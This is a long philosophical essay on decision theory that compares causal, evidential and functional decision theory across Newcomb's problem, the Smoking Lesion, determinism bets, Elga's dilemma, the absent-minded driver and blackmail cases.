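Causal decision theorists often use an intervention to compare acts while keeping the forecast fixed, even when the same earlier state produced both the forecast and the choice. An intervention sets a variable in a causal model from outside and cuts the links from its causes. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the player's earlier state to the forecast and to the choice. To evaluate two-boxing, the theorist deletes the arrow into the choice, sets the choice to "both boxes" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. EDT instead conditions on the choice. It keeps the arrow and treats the choice as evidence about its causes, so their probabilities change too.

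A theorist can delete the arrow and still agree that the player's brain caused his choice, because an intervention is a method of evaluating acts. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a valve jammed shut can set it to "shut" in her model and disconnect the thermostat that normally controls it. She still believes the real valve has a thermostat.

A separate online essay, about a player called Joe, shows how much depends on where in the causal chain we make the change. Joe is a physical system whose present state, let us suppose, determines that he will take both boxes. To ask what he would have received if he had taken one, we have to imagine a world that differs from ours somewhere. We could change only his choice, after the predictor has left. Or we could change his brain before the predictor examines it, which would alter the forecast too. If the predictor is 90%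 accurate and we start with an even chance that the million is there, the results are:

| What we imagine changing | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the choice, after the predictor has filled the boxes | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The player's brain, before the predictor examines it | $900,000 | $101,000 |

On this analysis, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which change is relevant to what Joe should do. Neither answer requires a choice that is both bound by its causes and free of them. An argument can still go wrong by switching between the rows. Someone who says that a two-boxer "would have been rich" with one box is relying on the second row. If the listener holds the contents of the boxes fixed, the statement is false, because this player's opaque box is empty.

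The change in the first row could actually happen. Suppose a stranger arrives after the predictor has gone and persuades Joe to two-box. If the predictor examined only Joe and did not foresee the stranger, the advice earns Joe an extra $1,000. If the predictor also took into account everyone Joe would meet, two-boxing still adds $1,000 to whatever the opaque box holds, but meeting such a persuasive adviser is a sign that the box is empty.

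Even the critic's narrower charge, that only the use of Newcomb's problem against CDT is paradoxical, seems too strong. An opponent of CDT can accept that the forecast and the choice have a common cause and that the choice does not affect what is in the box, and still hold that a rational person prefers the act that is a sign of riches. A causal decision theorist will reject that last claim, but it doesn't contradict the other two.

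*Contingent free choice* (Fourny, 2019), a paper from quantum theory, argues that the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on which of two definitions of free choice is assumed. Under independent free choice, a decision has no causal or statistical connection with anything it could not have caused, so if the player had chosen differently, the forecast would have stayed the same and been wrong. Under contingent free choice, the player could have chosen differently, but the forecast would then have been different too, and still correct. Fourny holds that the first assumption leads to taking two boxes and the second to taking one, and that both lines of reasoning are rational, so there is no paradox.

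This advice is useful to a theorist, who can state whether the forecast would have been right whatever the player had done. But independent free choice is a stronger assumption than a two-boxer needs, because it rules out any correlation between choice and forecast, as Wolpert and Benford's "Realist" does.

### A gene that makes every carrier smoke

In a case from the discussion of the 2009 essay, the decider's freedom is harder to defend. The case changes the Smoking Lesion so that a gene causes cancer and also makes every carrier decide to smoke, though carriers still feel that they are making a decision. Anyone who abstains therefore lacks the gene and won't get this cancer.

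The person who proposed the case thought it had the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Choosing to smoke reveals that you have the gene, just as taking two boxes reveals that the opaque box is empty. Someone who reasons that he either has the gene or doesn't, so he might as well enjoy a cigarette, ends up in the group that gets cancer.

An opponent asked what would happen if everyone learned EDT. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have the gene. EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be a sure sign of cancer. If all 1,000 people follow EDT, nobody smokes, but the case stipulates that the 200 carriers do. Learning EDT cannot remove a gene that people already have, so we must drop at least one assumption.

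The theorist could say that carriers smoke regardless of which theory they accept. A carrier convinced by EDT would then smoke anyway, perhaps because a craving overrides his conclusion. A theory can still rank smoking and abstaining, but the ranking makes no difference to what a carrier does, so his smoking is no evidence that he reasoned badly. Because no carrier can follow advice to abstain, the case cannot show which theory gives carriers better advice.

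Alternatively, the gene might work through the carrier's reasoning, by making him accept a theory that recommends smoking. Carriers would then successfully follow their theory, and nobody who successfully followed EDT would be a carrier. But a theorist could construct such a case against any theory. If a gene that causes cancer also makes people believe in EDT, believers in EDT will die young whether or not EDT is correct. The opponent called the device a fully general argument against any decision theory.

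The defender of the case replied that a perfect predictor creates the same difficulty, since it also leaves the player only one thing he can do. The comparison fails because the predictor's forecast depends on how the player decides. If all 1,000 players learned to take one box before the predictor examined them, it would forecast one-boxing and fill all 1,000 boxes. Any other policy would also have a consistent history. But inheritance settles who carries the gene before anyone learns decision theory, and there is no consistent history in which the 200 carriers follow a policy of abstaining.

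A small change makes the case usable by letting the gene influence the decision without determining it. If 90% of carriers smoke, and the other 10% abstain because they have reasoned that they should, a carrier can follow either theory.

### Betting on the past

A decider may believe in determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time settle everything that happens later, including his own act. Many people who believe this deliberate every day, so the theorist can't dismiss their decisions as impossible. Arif Ahmed has used such deciders to build cases against CDT.

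Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives one such case with convenient payoffs. The decider is certain that determinism is true and that he cannot affect the past or the laws of nature. He can raise his arm or keep it down. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, makes it inevitable that he keeps it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
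| He raises his arm | $10 | −$1 |
| He keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

Since he cannot affect P, CDT gives it the same probability p for both acts. Raising his arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. CDT therefore recommends raising it, by a margin of $9. But he knows before he chooses that if he raises his arm, P is false and he loses $1, and that if he keeps it down, P is true and he wins $1.

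Kment and Ahmed conclude that he should keep his arm down, as EDT recommends. To win the $10, someone would have to raise his arm when the past and the laws have made that impossible, so no one can win it. A perfect predictor likewise makes it impossible to win the $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem. The bet is harder for a causal decision theorist to defend, because the decider's own beliefs about the laws of nature rule out the prize, and making a predictor less reliable doesn't remove the difficulty.

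### Betting on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, the decider is confident that a deterministic theory D is true. Someone asks him whether D is true, and he cares only about answering correctly. Almost everyone thinks he should say yes.

On a common version of CDT, he should say no. To work out what would happen if the decider acted differently, this version holds the past fixed and allows a tiny breach of the laws just before the act. Suppose his probability for D is 0.9, and he thinks he is equally likely to say yes or no, whether or not D is true. Suppose too that if D is false, it would be false whichever answer he gave.

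| How things are | Probability | "Yes" would be | "No" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and he will say yes | 0.45 | Right | Right |
| D is true and he will say no | 0.45 | Wrong | Wrong |
| D is false | 0.10 | Wrong | Right |

In the first row, D is true and he says yes, so he is right. If he had said no, the past would have been the same and the laws would have been broken, so D would have been false and "no" would also have been correct. By the same reasoning, both answers are wrong in the second row. "Yes" therefore has a probability of 0.45 of being right and "no" has a probability of 0.55, so CDT recommends that he deny D even though he is 90% sure of it.

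A causal decision theorist could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly, which gives the right answer to both bets. But Kment shows that the same problem arises if the bet is reworded to ask whether the laws and the universe's actual state yesterday together rule out raising the arm.

### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), the philosopher Adam Elga, who accepts CDT, turned these difficulties into a general proof. He describes two decisions by a person who has the same beliefs in both, including a probability above 1/2 for D. In the first, the person raises a hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and wants only to be right.

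In the second decision, he cares about H, the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that he raises his hand now. He values the truth of H at M and keeping his hand down at a smaller amount, T. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box and keeping his hand down in place of taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist will want him to raise his hand in the first decision and keep it down in the second.

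Most versions of EDT and CDT value an act by supposing that the decider performs it and calculating the expected value of the result, but they differ over what supposing involves. Elga proves that no single way of supposing gives both desired answers. If we suppose that the decider raises his hand, let a be the probability that H and D are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D is false. If we suppose that he keeps it down, H and D cannot both be true, and we let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, and f the probability that both are false.

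The first answer requires a > d + f.

The second requires M × (a + b) < M × d + T no matter how large M is compared with T, so a + b ≤ d.

Since none of these probabilities can be negative, the first condition makes a greater than d and the second makes a no greater than d.

The conflict comes from the instruction to hold fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Suppose D has a probability of 0.9, and the decider tries to hold both D and H fixed. If he supposes that he raises his hand, D can be true only if H is, so H must have a probability of at least 0.9. If he supposes that he keeps it down, D and H exclude each other, so H can have a probability of at most 0.1. H cannot have the same probability in both cases, so he cannot hold both D and H fixed.

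The complaint in the 2009 essay applies more strongly here than in the usual Newcomb's problem. A decider who is certain of determinism believes that the past and the laws leave only one act possible, but under CDT he must compare two acts while holding the past and the laws fixed. Elga says that causal decision theorists must give up one of the two answers or the assumption that the same way of supposing works for both decisions. He finds each hard to give up and does not choose among them.

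### Fusco's answer

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof uses the same probabilities for both decisions, and she argues that a decider's probabilities change as he deliberates about different prizes.

She illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. An almost perfect predictor has left the woman $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. The woman starts out 75% sure that she will stay. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look better still.

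In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever the forecast. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends going, because going earns her $5 more whatever she believes. She begins both problems with the same probabilities, but ends the first almost certain that she will stay and the second almost certain that she will go.

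According to Fusco, Elga's decider can do the same. As he moves towards raising his hand to endorse D, he becomes more confident that D predicted he would raise it. In the other decision, he moves towards keeping his hand down and becomes more confident that D predicted that. The proof shows only that he cannot justify both choices with the same final probabilities, which he never needs to do.

If he faced both decisions at once, he would have only one set of final probabilities. But the payoffs would add up, and the combined problem might no longer be a Newcomb problem. For example, if a correct answer about D is worth $2,000 and keeping his hand down is worth $1,000, keeping it down no longer dominates. Fusco concludes that CDT can permit him to raise his hand for the $2,000.

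Her answer has a drawback. In the version of CDT she prefers, an act is permissible if it does at least as well as the alternatives once the decider is nearly certain of performing it. The woman in Hoboken may therefore stay for $10 or go for $15. EDT recommends only the $15, and it is hard to see why a theory should treat the smaller sum as equally acceptable.

### Kment's answer

Kment changes CDT so that the decider still holds fixed what he cannot affect, but evaluates each act assuming it is compatible with those facts. In the bet on the past, raising the arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if P is false, so it is worth −$1. Keeping it down is compatible with them only if P is true, so it is worth $1.

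Kment's theory agrees with EDT if the decider is certain that facts beyond his influence determine what he does, and with CDT if he is certain that they do not. If he is unsure, it takes a weighted average of the two. Its recommendation in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on whether he thinks something has already determined his choice.

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the decider thinks the million is equally likely to be there or not. If he is certain that nothing determines his choice in advance, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. These values stay the same if he believes that earlier facts give one of the acts a chance of 99%, 99.9% or 99.99%. If he is certain that earlier facts determine his act completely, the values change to $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

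Critics find such a jump implausible. Kment replies that it comes from an equally abrupt change in what the decider assumes. If earlier facts determine his act, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with them means assuming that he will one-box, which is strong evidence of a full box. If they leave both acts possible, he learns nothing from the assumption. This explains the jump, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that a chance of 99.99% and a chance of 100% should lead to nearly the same advice.

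The theory also favours one-boxing more often than the two extreme cases suggest. Let x be the decider's probability that earlier facts determine his choice, and suppose that he thinks himself equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor equally accurate, whether or not they do. The weight on EDT's values is then x/(2 − x), and one-boxing comes out ahead when

979,000 × x/(2 − x) > 1,000 × (2 − 2x)/(2 − x)

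which holds when x is above about 0.002. Anyone who gives determinism even a 1% chance should take one box. A theorist who wants to test this theory has to say what the decider believes about determinism, which descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually leave out.

James Joyce takes a different view of these bets. If D is true, one of the decider's apparent options is impossible, so he isn't really making a decision. Joyce concludes that he should compare the options only on the assumption that D is false. Kment answers with another bet:

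| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

The decider is almost certain of determinism, but if he ignores the first column, he will bet against it to gain a dollar. That seems clearly wrong, and it suggests that people who think their acts are determined still have to take that possibility into account when they choose.

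### Probabilities for one's own acts

Fusco's decider must be able to become more confident at will that he is going to perform either act. She accepts that if he cannot, Joyce may be right to doubt that he faces a decision. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn both hold that a person cannot assign any probabilities to the acts he is currently choosing between, a view Levi sums up as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

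One of Levi's reasons is that a decider who is already certain what he will do has nothing left to decide. If he is sure that he will choose rationally, and can work out which act is rational, he can conclude that he will not perform any of the others. But an act that he is certain not to perform is no longer an option for him. This is a problem for someone who predicts his choice with certainty before making it, but less of a problem for someone who is still working out what is best and thinks he will probably take one box.

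Another argument assumes that the prices people will pay for bets measure the probabilities they assign. A man who values tea one dollar more than coffee would pay up to $99 for a ticket that pays $100 if he orders coffee, because he could buy it and then order coffee. For the same reason, he would pay up to $100 for the same kind of ticket on tea. These prices would imply probabilities of 0.99 and 1. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive acts cannot add up to more than 1, so the prices do not measure how likely he thinks each order is.

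The argument is weak because each ticket gives him a new reason to order the drink it names. The price he would pay reflects what he would do with the ticket, not what he expected to do without it. A runner who could deliberately lose a race might pay a high price for a bet on her own defeat, but still think she will probably win if nobody offers her one. Similarly, he may have expectations about which drink he will order even though bets can't measure them.

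Włodek Rabinowicz, Joyce and Alan Hájek defend the view that people can assign probabilities to their own acts. People say how likely they are to accept a job next month or to skip the gym tonight, and it would be odd if they lost these opinions as soon as they started to think about the choice. Joyce adds that these opinions are special because people tend to do what they decide to do. A decider who makes up his mind to take one box can become confident that he will, whatever his past behaviour suggested.

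If Levi and Spohn are right that a decider cannot assign probabilities to his own options, then the decider in Newcomb's problem cannot assign a probability to the million being in the box either. If he accepts that the predictor is 90% accurate whichever option he takes, his probability p for the million and his probability q for taking one box must satisfy p = 0.1 + 0.8q. Any value he gives p therefore commits him to a value for q. For example, p = 0.5 requires q = 0.5. CDT can still recommend taking both boxes, since doing so is worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

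Other cases give CDT no such escape. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a traveller can go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago, almost certainly names the city the traveller will choose, and he dies if he goes to the city it names. In Fusco's version, survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0. If the traveller thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the book says "Damascus", going to Aleppo is worth 6 and going to Damascus is worth 4. As he sets out for Aleppo, he becomes more confident that the book says "Aleppo", and Damascus starts to look better. To work out what CDT recommends, a theorist has to specify how likely the traveller thinks he is to go to each city, and at what point in his deliberation.

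## Settling whether an act, a policy or a way of deciding is chosen

In Death in Damascus, the traveller can ride to either of two cities, only one of which is in Death's appointment book. He doesn't know which one, so "go to the city Death isn't visiting" is not an option for him in the way that "go to Aleppo" is. Listing it as an option would make the decision look easy, because EDT and CDT would both recommend it, but the traveller still wouldn't know where to go.

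Two theorists can agree on every fact of a case and still give different answers, because one compares the acts the decider can take now and the other compares policies or ways of making decisions. The theorist therefore has to settle what the decider is choosing between before asking which choice is best.

### What can count as an option

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) imagines someone who finds a shrub and wonders whether to try a berry. It is a blueberry, but she thinks it might be a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose she is 90% sure that it is a blueberry, and that eating a blueberry is worth 1 to her, eating a tutsan berry −20 and eating nothing 0. "Eat a berry from this shrub" then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so she should not eat one. "Eat a blueberry" would be worth 1, because that description rules out the poisonous berry.

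An option should therefore not include anything the decider is unsure about. One way to make this precise is to require that she could become certain of the option just by deciding on it. If she holds one berry of each kind and can't tell them apart, eating the blueberry fails this requirement. She knows that one of her possible choices amounts to eating it, but no decision could make her certain that she is doing so.

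Options also have to distinguish all the acts the decider could perform, which conflicts with the requirement of certainty. Schwarz borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim for the wind and the quirks of his rifle. The marksman can hold the rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and "shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish them. Specifying the exact angles of his joints would distinguish them, but he doesn't know those angles and couldn't become certain of them by deciding to shoot.

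Someone may be surer that she will try to raise her arm than that it will go up, but treating attempts as the options would not help with the marksman, whose attempts are as hard to describe as his acts. Schwarz proposes giving an arbitrary label to each internal state that controls behaviour, and treating the labels as the options. A robot might learn that command X usually moves it to the left, but less reliably on a slippery floor. The label X contains no information about the floor, so the robot can be certain that it has chosen X without being certain where it will end up.

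Schwarz accepts that ordinary descriptions are good enough for most purposes. The description "take both boxes" leaves out the risk that the player will faint on the way, but that risk hardly affects the comparison. It can be harder to settle how much of the decider's behaviour a single choice covers.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). He can't tell the exits apart, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

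He therefore needs one plan for both exits. If he plans to leave at any exit he reaches, he gets 0, and if he plans to keep driving, he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. In nine typical trips he takes the first exit three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times, for a total of 12.

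Now suppose he has set out with this plan and comes to an exit. In nine trips he sees the first exit nine times and the second six times, so he gives a probability of 9/15 = 3/5 to being at the first. He reconsiders his plan, and treats his new choice of p as covering this exit and any later one. At the first exit the plan is worth 4p − 3p², as before. At the second it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

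3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This reaches its maximum of 1.8 when p = 1/3, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He now wants to change the plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit. Yet if he continued with probability 1/3 on every trip, he would average only 1.

The trouble arises partly because he keeps his probability of being at the first exit at 3/5, which is correct only if he passes that exit two times in three. If he passes it one time in three, the probability is 3/4, and the same calculation then recommends p = 1/2. If he keeps correcting this probability and recalculating, he settles at p = 4/9. His beliefs are then consistent with his behaviour, but he averages about 1.19 per trip, still less than he would average under the plan he made in the bar.

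The original plan is worth 1.6 at an exit, where the average is over exits, and 4/3 in the bar, where the average is over trips. Averaging over exits counts each trip that reaches the second exit twice, and those are the trips that avoid the disastrous area. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) observes that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information.

### Whether he controls one turn or two

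The same three economists, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), deny that the example contains any inconsistency. A driver at an exit can turn the wheel only there. Whatever he does at the other exit, he does when he is at it, so he should treat that turn as fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, the two acts are worth:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

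Continuing with probability 2/3 is the only plan the driver has no reason to change. If he expected to continue more often than that at the other exit, he would do better to leave now, and if he expected to continue less often, he would do better to drive on.

A tie between exiting and driving on doesn't give the driver a reason to follow the plan either, since by this calculation he loses nothing by taking the exit. He needs the plan he made at the bar to tell him how often to do each. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept this, and say that he can coordinate his choices at the two exits only before he sets out.

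Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that it is plausible, but not necessary, to assume that the driver controls only a single turn. They ask why he should think that changing his mind at one exit is no evidence about what he does at the other, where his circumstances are identical. They doubt that decision theory can give a definite answer, and suggest that the problem allows several reasonable analyses.

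That seems too pessimistic, because a theorist can say what the driver controls. If he steers by hand, he controls one turn. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves describe a driver who uses a computer program at each exit. He can type "N" to replace it with one that will make all the remaining turns. Suppose the replacement continues with probability 1/3. If he is sure that he would have kept the old program at any earlier exit, he should replace it now, by the calculation that gave 1.8. But if he always types "N", he can only face the choice at the first exit, because the replacement makes every later turn. There the replacement is worth 1 and keeping the old program throughout is worth 4/3. The theorist has to specify both the controls and what the driver believes about how he has used them.

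### Taking a box, signing a contract, being a one-boxer

In Newcomb's problem, too, the answer depends on what the decider controls. Suppose that, before the predictor examines him, someone offers him an enforceable contract to take one box. If the predictor is 90% accurate both for people who sign and for people who don't, signing is worth $900,000, while not signing and taking both boxes is worth $101,000. CDT recommends signing, and paying up to $799,000 for the chance, because signing influences the prediction. This is consistent with its recommendation to take both boxes once they are filled, since his choice can no longer influence the prediction by then.

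Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this contract with one that would bind someone in the Smoking Lesion not to smoke. A follower of CDT would refuse that contract even if offered it before any cancer developed, because signing would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without changing her chance of having the lesion. They conclude that the two cases differ in a way that matters to the decision, although in both the act is only a sign of the good or bad outcome.

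In most versions of Newcomb's problem, nobody offers a contract, and the decider learns of the game only after the forecast. He may still be the sort of person who one-boxes, perhaps because he has a habit of keeping to plans that would have benefited him. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) examines several theories that tell people to act as such a person would. David Gauthier proposed that the decider should now carry out the plan that had the highest expected utility at some earlier time. This rule recommends taking one box if the earlier time is before the forecast and both boxes if it is after, but Gauthier did not say which time to use.

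Edward McClennen used the time when the decider actually made a resolution. A decider who had no warning of the game made no resolution, so he takes both boxes. In Christopher Meacham's version, the decider does what he would have bound himself to do given the beliefs he had before he acquired any evidence. Greene objects that someone with no evidence wouldn't know what day it was. If the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, the decider benefits from binding himself to one box only if that time has not yet passed. With a nearly perfect predictor, two-boxing is better if he assigns a probability below about 0.001 to its not having passed, and it is hard to say what probability he should assign.

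### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that doesn't depend on contracts, resolutions or dates. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), a decider should treat his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act, and ask which output would have the best results. If another system computes the same function, or models it accurately, its output has to match his. Similarly, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither influences the other.

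In the simplest example, a prisoner and her psychological twin choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, which is worth $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Under FDT, the prisoner reasons that both are computing the same function, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

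FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason, since an accurate predictor has something like a twin of the decider in its mind. EDT agrees with FDT in both cases but not in the Smoking Lesion. The lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so under FDT the chance of cancer is the same whether the function returns "smoke" or "abstain", and the theory recommends smoking.

In one blackmail case, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a victim's secret, costing him $1,000,000, unless he sends her $1,000. She predicts how people will respond, and runs the program and sends the blackmail letter only if she expects the person to pay. Once the letter has arrived, EDT and CDT both recommend paying, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse hardly ever receive the letter. If she wrongly sends it to 0.09% of refusers, a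 policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Refusing is cheaper as long as her error rate is below 0.1%.

| Case | Best act now, under CDT | Best commitment beforehand, under CDT | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking Lesion | Smoke | Stay free to smoke | Smoke |
| Blackmail letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

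In these cases, FDT recommends what a follower of CDT would have bound himself to do if he had had the chance. This match would no longer hold if the predictor had modelled the decider's reasoning before the decider was born. Nothing he signed could have influenced that forecast, but FDT would still recommend taking one box.

### Schwarz's objections to FDT

Schwarz's blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* includes parts of his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's work. He finds their advice to refuse blackmail insane. In his version, a victim can escape ruin by paying $1 and knows he will never be in this position again. The victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, even if people who refuse to pay seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz admits that he can't prove this from neutral premises, and thinks that his opponents can't prove their view that way either.

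Schwarz also objects that the calculation can involve supposing a mathematical falsehood. If the function returns "both boxes" for a given input, it is mathematically false that it returns "one box" for that input. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood, so supposing this one would imply both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz wonders why they don't have the decider suppose that he is the kind of person who takes one box, which is at least possible.

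This gap affects what a theorist has to specify in a case. FDT treats a twin as computing the decider's function and a lesion as not computing it, but many predictors fall between the two. Neal's predictor, which sorts people by attributes such as height, doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so its success looks more like the lesion's correlation with smoking. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, even though the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one.

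Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and Schwarz concludes that its followers lead much worse lives here than followers of CDT. A defender of FDT could answer that this comparison leaves out the people who were never born because their fathers decided against having children. The two sides would then disagree about whom to count, as they do in the blackmail case.

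### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Critics of CDT argue that two-boxing must be irrational because one-boxers end up richer. This argument is known by their taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" It relies on the principle that if a theory's followers can expect to do worse than another's, this counts against the theory.

Greene and the proponents of FDT both reject the usual reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Their reason is that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever the person's reasons. Greene thinks causal decision theorists should instead accept that rational people end up worse off in this problem. He also denies that the argument establishes EDT, because when both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends taking both, and its followers end up as poor as everyone else who does.

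A better reply from causal decision theorists is that the two groups did not have the same opportunities. With 500 players of each kind and a 90% accurate predictor, 450 of the one-boxers faced a full box, but only 50 of the two-boxers did. In bridge, a pair may similarly win because they held better cards, so organisers of duplicate bridge give the same hands to players at different tables. If we likewise compare only players who faced the same contents, the two-boxers always come out $1,000 ahead.

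A critic can answer that nobody deals bridge hands according to how the players are expected to bid, whereas the predictor filled the boxes according to what it expected each person to do. A comparison that holds the contents fixed therefore leaves out one of the effects of being a one-boxer. This is a good answer if we want to know what sort of person it is better to be, but it doesn't show that someone at the boxes would gain anything by taking only one.

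The raw averages can mislead even about what sort of person it is best to be, because a predictor that uses only age and education won't change its prediction when someone adopts a different theory. To find out how a theory affects its followers' outcomes, we have to vary the theory while keeping their other attributes the same.

The reply about opportunities doesn't work in every case. Suppose the traveller in Death in Damascus thinks the appointment book is equally likely to name either city, and that survival is worth $1,000,000 to him. Arif Ahmed adds an offer: for $1, the traveller can choose his city by tossing a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict. By CDT's usual calculation, each city is worth $500,000 and the coin toss is worth $499,999 after the fee, so he should refuse. But half of those who pay for the toss survive, and nearly all of those who refuse it die. Unequal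 opportunities can't explain this difference, because every traveller could have gone to a safe city.

Greene suggests that a causal decision theorist could redescribe the options. The traveller's deliberation ends in a tie between the cities, so his real choice is between a tie-breaking method that Death can foresee and one, the coin, that Death can't. CDT then recommends paying $1 for the coin. Whether the case counts against CDT therefore depends on whether the options are the cities or the ways of picking one.

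### Greene's experiments

Greene defends what he calls success-first theories by comparing decision theorists with scientists who test drugs. In an experiment, we vary one thing and measure its effect on another, and in Newcomb's problem we can choose what to vary. If we vary the act and hold fixed whatever it can't influence, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If we vary the decision theory, we have to start the experiment when someone could adopt the theory. If that is before the forecast, followers of a one-boxing theory get the million and followers of a two-boxing theory usually don't.

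In the Smoking Lesion, both experiments support smoking. Neither Susan's act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so they change only how much she enjoys herself. Greene can therefore recommend one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the Smoking Lesion while using only causal effects. But he doesn't think the method applies if the predictor made its forecast before the decider was born. Studying that case would mean comparing ways of producing deciders rather than theories a decider could adopt.

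A fair test also requires the decider's beliefs to be accurate. Nozick wrote only that the decider has great confidence in the predictor, which doesn't guarantee that one-boxers get rich, because the predictor might be a fraud who leaves every box empty. Greene rules out such errors by imagining a situation in which the real chances match the decider's probabilities, and then works out the average results. For theories meant for ideal reasoners, he also gives the decider unlimited powers of calculation.

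Greene varies the theory because he thinks rationality shouldn't be a handicap. Among people with equal abilities, beliefs and luck, he thinks, the most rational should tend to do best. A causal decision theorist can agree and still recommend taking both boxes, by counting the contents of the opaque box as part of the decider's luck. Greene counts them as a result of the theory the decider follows. The experiments make clear what each side is measuring, but they don't settle which measurement determines whether an act is rational.

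### Cases that reward or punish a theory

For any decision theory, a theorist can invent a case in which its followers do badly, as with the gene that causes both cancer and belief in EDT. Greene compares such cases to testing a flu treatment by poisoning everyone who receives it. The placebo would do better, but we would learn nothing about the treatment. He therefore excludes cases in which the reward or punishment depends on the agent's theory itself. Newcomb's problem is not excluded, because someone who takes one box out of superstition does as well as someone who follows EDT, as long as the predictor predicts this.

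Yudkowsky and Soares call a case fair if the decider's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on his behaviour in that case. They have found no intuitively fair case in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit in a note that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a theorist could copy someone who follows FDT, show the copy and the players two buttons, and pay $100 to any player who presses the button that the copy doesn't. Followers of FDT will always lose, while followers of other theories may win. The payment depends only on which button a player presses, yet the game seems designed to make FDT lose.

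Schwarz adds that "depends on" is ambiguous. A causal decision theorist will say that winnings in Newcomb's problem also depend on what is already in the opaque box, which the decider can't control, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. FDT does best only if "depends" means the kind of dependence that FDT itself uses. A definition of fairness therefore can't settle the dispute unless both sides already accept it.

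### Advising a decider and designing one

A friend advising someone who has just opened the blackmail letter starts from what the victim now knows and can still do, so the natural advice is to pay. An engineer building a machine that blackmailers will study has to consider how it would respond in every situation it might meet, including ones that a predictor only imagines. She therefore has good reason to build a machine that refuses.

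Schwarz comes close to saying that both are right because they are answering different questions. He agrees that the engineer's question makes sense and that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT in a world like ours, but he doesn't think this makes refusal rational for the person holding the letter.

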